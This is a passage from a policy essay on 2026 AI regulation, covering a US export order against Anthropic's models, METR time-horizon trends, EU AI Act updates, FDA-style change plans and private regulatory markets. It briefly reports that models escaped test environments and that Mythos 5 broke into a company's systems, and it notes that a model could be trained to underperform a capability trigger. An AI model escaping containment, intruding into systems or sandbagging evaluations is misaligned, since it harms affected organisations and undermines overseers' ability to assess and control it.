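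In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics of the order take this as evidence that BIS currently lacks that power. The bill suggests that many members of Congress thought so, although legislatures sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the general law for challenging federal agencies, so a company usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. If the government can lift each order before a judge rules, it may be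 able to keep using a power that a court would reject after a full hearing.

### Emergency measure or arbitrary licence

Supporters of the order can argue that a doubtful legal power was better than none. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a better reason for the order than the dispute over one jailbreak, since even a short delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. Anthropic's later disclosure that Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's systems during a test also supports caution about the model, although the June letter was not about that risk.

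But the order also took the models away from defenders, and more than 100 security researchers objected that it was hampering their work. The 26 June arrangement, which returned Mythos 5 to organisations that protect essential services, suited the government's stated aim much better. The government could have started with that arrangement, since most of the public never had access to Mythos 5.

Some people who want the government to be able to block dangerous models still opposed the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order the worst version of a licensing system, because the government acted after release without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It also notes that the government's motives are hard to judge because it was already feuding with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right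 to stop working with the company. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, but warns that secret rules would let a president approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's.

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process and of proportionate remedies. An inspector who finds a dirty kitchen can give the restaurant a week to clean it before closing it. Under export law, Commerce could require a licence and then negotiate, but it had no established procedure for telling an AI company to fix a filter by a set date. Rozenshtein and Anthropic also want Congress to set clear standards and a fair process, although they disagree with officials, and sometimes with each other, about the June order.

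Better officials could have written a narrower order and explained it. They would still have had to use a law that separates people by nationality, when the danger came from what some users might do with the model. The order didn't apply to American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic had to shut out everyone.

### Where the power stops

Export controls take effect quickly. Commerce removed two models from worldwide use three days after their release, whereas ordinary rule-making can take months or years. This speed was possible only because Anthropic kept the models on its own servers. Commerce could not have recalled open weights, and export regulations generally exempt software that anyone can freely obtain.

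The order also had no effect on models that foreign companies run abroad. Anthropic says the models that could reproduce the exploit include Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to such models, and CEPA, a think tank, argues that the episode helped Chinese competitors. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The controls may still delay the spread, as the government hoped to do in June, but only until a rival has an equally capable model.

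The government took a more conventional approach in November. A new BIS rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls how data centres use a physical product that already needs a licence, so BIS does not have to treat each remote session as an export of the chip.

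| Government action in 2026 | Legally binding? | Published standards? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order to Anthropic | Yes | No | Foreign nationals' access to two named models |
| June request to OpenAI | No | No | The launch of GPT-5.6 |
| August framework | No | No | The most capable closed models |
| November chip rule | Yes | Yes | Advanced chips in data centres serving certain foreign companies |

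The November rule gives companies a published text they can plan around, which Anthropic did not have in June. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for models by publishing a control based on technical measurements. That would replace a secret letter with a common standard. But a company could still challenge any control on ordinary chatbot use unless Congress or a court settled whether remote access is an export.

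## Can rules be updated fast enough?

The November chip rule gave companies a published text to plan around. But a published rule helps only while it fits the technology, and legislatures often take years to replace an outdated one.

### How far AI moves while legislators write a law

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model succeeds at it in 50% of attempts. METR calculates this by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software.

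In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Suppose a law takes two years from its first draft to its first legal duty. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in those two years, growing about 100-fold. If a model could manage a 27-hour task when drafting began, its successor could manage 2,700 hours of work by the end, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

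The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. If they doubled every seven months, tasks would be only about 11 times as long after two years. The trend holds up well under different treatments of METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Even a 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would leave the two-year increase between 67-fold and 170-fold. The time horizons themselves are less certain, since a consistent error in those human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

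A model's capability does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that models have almost as much trouble with a two-minute task as with a thirty-minute one. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

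Progress may also be slower in work that a program can't easily check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. Naam points out that between June and October 2026 the time horizon for real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's chart would predict. A time horizon also doesn't measure danger. A model that can do a month of accounting may be no more dangerous than one that can do a day of it, while a small improvement in virology could make a model much more dangerous.

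Legislators therefore need to rewrite a law only when one of its assumptions stops being true, not at every doubling. It is hard to predict when an assumption will fail. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

### The EU's AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it assumed that each AI system had a particular purpose, such as marking exams or scoring loan applicants, and it set duties according to how risky that purpose was. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) describes how this scheme failed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The same model could diagnose an illness, write a story and produce software, so it didn't fit into any single risk category. Although the draft's language was deliberately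 broad, no reading of it could solve this problem. The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models, under which training compute determines which models carry the heaviest duties.

Schrepel thinks the EU managed this only because it had not yet adopted the Act. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the technology then changed again. Developers began to rely on run-time computing and frequent updates, which fitted poorly with a compute threshold and duties before release, and the EU had to adjust further through a code of practice.

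The Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk AI were due to begin two years later, or three for AI in products such as medical devices. But the standards bodies fell behind in supplying the technical details, and companies faced duties without an agreed way to meet them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. The duties for hiring, credit scoring and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. A company selling a hiring tool will not have to obey the high-risk rules until more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

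The EU took more than three years to pass the Act and about eight months to postpone part of it. Changing a date quickly does not mean legislators could redesign a law at the same speed.

### Updating rules without a new law

Governments have several ways to update a rule without starting again.

| Method | Who can change what | How fast | Check | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the list of high-risk uses | Several months | Parliament or the national governments can block it | Not for the threshold |
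| Code of practice (EU) | Experts, with comments from companies and others, spell out duties for general-purpose models | About ten months for the first code | The Commission decides whether the code is adequate | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Technical standards (EU) | Standards bodies define ways to meet the high-risk duties | Often years | The Commission decides whether to recognise them | Late, which contributed to the delay |
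| Yearly review (California) | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions for SB 53 | One year, plus the time to pass a bill | The legislature votes | First report due by 1 January 2027 |
| Expiry date | Legislators must renew a rule or lose it | On a date fixed in advance | A new vote | Rarely in AI law |

A delegated act lets the Commission amend the less essential parts of an EU law. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold this way when necessary, for example because training methods have improved. The Commission must first consult national experts. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The Commission has kept the threshold at 10^25 even though better methods have made it a poorer guide to ability. It cannot use a delegated act to redefine "AI system" or ban another practice,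 which would require a new law.

The Commission must review the AI Act's high-risk list and banned practices every year, and most of the rest every four years. Schrepel compared eight recent EU digital laws and found the AI Act unusually adaptable in some respects, partly because it has an expert board that can recommend changes. But only the Commission can start a formal revision, so one institution has to notice each problem, understand it and find time to act. Schrepel proposes letting member states that together have at least 35% of the EU's population demand a review.

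A code of practice can go into more detail than a law. A company that signs the EU's code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, and a company that refuses must show this another way. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign the first version. The EU can revise the code quickly, but a much stricter version might lose signatories.

California's yearly review produces only advice, which the legislature could ignore. The obvious subject for the first report is SB 53's compute threshold, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that.

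An expiry date makes it harder for legislators to ignore an outdated rule, but it can also end a good one. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it, so opponents didn't have to win a vote to repeal it. AI law has a few expiry dates that are narrower in scope. For example, the Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the governments object.

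### Starting with principles

A broad principle needs fewer amendments than a detailed rule. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a requirement that frontier systems be "safe and secure" with one that names the exact test a developer must run. The detailed rule is easier to follow and enforce, but it may soon be out of date, and companies may comply with it without making anything safer.

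Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles, have regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge improves. For example, a law might first require developers to keep models from reaching outside systems during tests, and inspectors would see which methods worked. After the escapes of 2026, regulators could have added a rule requiring someone to check the internet connection before every hacking test.

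This plan depends on several assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list. One is that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. That is probably true, but they also describe regulators as short of expertise and information, and close supervision needs a lot of both. Another assumption is that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. Google can pay lawyers to work out what "safe and secure" means, but a start-up may not be able to.

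Principles can also fail if they rest on the wrong categories, as the EU's 2021 draft did.

### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists changes it may later make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without a new application.

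Suppose a company sells a tool that reads chest X-rays of adults and moves likely cases of collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's queue. The company's plan lets it retrain the tool every three months on scans from more hospitals. Before releasing a new version, the company must test it on 2,000 scans not used for training, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. The new version must find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of the other scans. The scans come equally from four makes of X-ray machine, and the new version must find at least 88% of the collapsed lungs in the scans from each make.

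The spring version finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs (94%) and raises 144 false alarms on the other 1,600 scans (9%). Both results are good enough, but on scans from one make of machine the tool finds only 83 of 100 collapsed lungs, so the company cannot release it and hospitals keep the old version. The company adds more scans from that make of machine to the training data and tests the next version on a fresh set. If that version passes, the company can release it immediately and tell hospitals what has changed.

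The company would need new approval to let the tool read children's scans, look for lung cancer or dismiss normal scans without a radiologist. These are new uses, and the FDA has not considered how much harm a mistake would do in them.

The plan must also specify which earlier version the company compares each new one with. If the plan allowed each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points. Comparing every version with the one the FDA approved prevents this.

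Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model. The X-ray tool has one job, and radiologists can check how well the tool does it. Training a general model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into computers, whether or not the plan mentions hacking.

A regulator could still approve a limited plan. It might let the developer correct factual errors, reduce unnecessary refusals and strengthen filters, as long as every version passed tests for hacking, help with biological weapons and unauthorised actions. A new pretraining run, a large jump in hacking ability, or permission for the model to work alone for days instead of hours would require a full evaluation. Regulators could spend their time on the largest changes. But a small change can matter too, as when Anthropic left the practice out of Mythos 5's training.

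Change plans seem better suited to products built on general models. A regulator could allow a company whose software drafts radiology reports to switch to a newer model once that model passes a fixed set of tests on reports. The general model's developer would have to keep the old model running until the tests were finished, which could be expensive if it replaces its models every few months.

### Regulatory markets

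The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think governments will never keep up by writing the technical rules themselves. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the required results and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another.

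For driverless cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might inspect the cars' software, while another might collect driving data and use AI to spot risky behaviour. If a new model made a test useless, a private regulator could replace the test without waiting for the legislature. Hadfield and Clark also expect competition between private regulators to attract investment in better ways to regulate AI, which they doubt governments could develop themselves.

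The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave high ratings to investments that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark reply that these agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their mistakes. Under their proposal, a private regulator could lose its licence if it missed the government's targets. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that the regulator's market share would then fall to zero. Competitors would have a reason to expose cheating, and a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand AI companies.

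This is a good reply when failures are common enough to measure. If one regulator's driverless cars crash twice as often as another's, the government will find out. The reply is much weaker for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient regulator has two clients, and each has a 3% chance per year of causing a disaster, compared with 1% under a careful regulator. The lenient regulator still has a 74% chance of getting through five years without a disaster (0.97^10). To discover the problem, the government would have to examine the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

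Competing regulators would also have very few potential customers in frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies are too few to support such a market. Even the five to ten American developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted might support only two or three regulators, and a regulator with three clients would depend heavily on each of them. A market for regulators of hiring tools or medical software looks more promising because those fields have many more companies and more frequent results.

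The closest existing model that Hadfield discusses is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It can fine brokers or expel them from the market. But FINRA has no competitor, and the SEC approves its rules instead of judging it by results. FINRA's record therefore can't show whether competition would make private regulators better or more lenient.

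### Stable rules and democratic control

Companies starting a project need to know what the law will require when they finish it. Suppose a developer starts a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, and the Commission lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^24 halfway through. The developer may then need security and testing staff it had no reason to hire before. The Commission could apply the new threshold only to training runs that start after a certain date, but the change would then not cover models already in training.

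Schrepel argues that companies can plan for changing rules if they know in advance when officials will review them and what evidence could lead to a change. The paper compares this to traffic lights in Amsterdam that turn green sooner when enough cyclists are waiting. Cyclists can obey the lights without knowing how the timing works. The comparison makes changing rules look somewhat easier to follow than they are, because a green light always means the same thing, whereas an amended rule may require a company to do something new. Small firms would find this hardest. Schrepel replies that outdated rules cost them money too, and that governments can offer simpler forms and longer deadlines.

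Rapid updates also give more power to people whom voters did not elect. The European Parliament can reject a delegated act but cannot amend it, and voters have even less influence over a standards committee. Hadfield warns that industry bodies are already deciding how much risk is acceptable while supposedly filling in technical details. Legislators could make that decision themselves and let officials update only the measurements, but the two are hard to separate. Raising the EU's training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would be a technical update, but it could also exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the heavier duties unless the Commission designated them individually.

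If officials can tighten a rule quickly, they can usually loosen it quickly too. President Biden's executive order imposed reporting duties on AI developers without waiting for Congress, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A statute would have taken longer to pass but been much harder to repeal.

Schrepel sees making rules easier to loosen as an advantage, since legislatures seldom repeal burdensome rules and these hurt small firms most. This is reasonable for paperwork that has proved useless. It is riskier for rules against catastrophes, because several years without one may mean that the rule is working, that it is unnecessary, or that the country has been lucky. For these rules, a legislature could let officials tighten a requirement immediately for six months, after which the change would lapse unless legislators confirmed it. To loosen a requirement, officials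 would first have to publish their evidence and wait for comments.

### The case for waiting

Leicht argued in July 2025 that nobody yet knew enough to regulate AI comprehensively. The Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht welcomed the vote and supported transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations. But he thought wider rules depended on unresolved technical questions, such as whether developers would keep relying on run-time computing. A government that guessed wrong could build the wrong institutions and use up political support it would need later.

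Schrepel adds that early rules can prevent useful products without anyone noticing. Regulators can count accidents and compliance costs, but not the companies that nobody founded. This loss is real, although the accidents that a rule prevented are equally hard to count.

Waiting for clear evidence of harm is also risky. Leicht concedes that a model may be just short of a dangerous ability for months and then gain it through a minor improvement, leaving little time to pass a law. Leicht doubts that a legislature could prepare by passing a law whose duties begin only when models reach a certain level of ability. A vague trigger would leave companies unsure when the duties apply, and a developer could avoid a precise one by training a model to perform below it. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that might do nothing for years.

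Schrepel would use triggers mainly to start reviews. If harmful incidents reached a set number, officials would have to propose changing the rule or explain why it should stay the same. Developers would have less reason to manipulate this kind of trigger, because reaching it would not automatically impose a new duty.

Governments could also use the time to learn more. Hadfield proposes a confidential national register in which developers would disclose the size of their most advanced models, the data and tests they used, and the risks they knew about, but would not have to meet a safety standard. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, so foreign developers would need to register too. The government could stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. The June order against Anthropic is a good reason to write the grounds for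 suspension into the law.

Leicht wrote a year before models escaped from their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Those incidents weaken the case for delaying some specific duties, such as isolating test computers and reporting escapes, which would probably remain useful however developers train their next models. The incidents are much less help in deciding which test scores should block a release or how much compute should make a model subject to the law. A government could reasonably settle those details later, but it should start hiring inspectors now because it will need them whichever rules it chooses.
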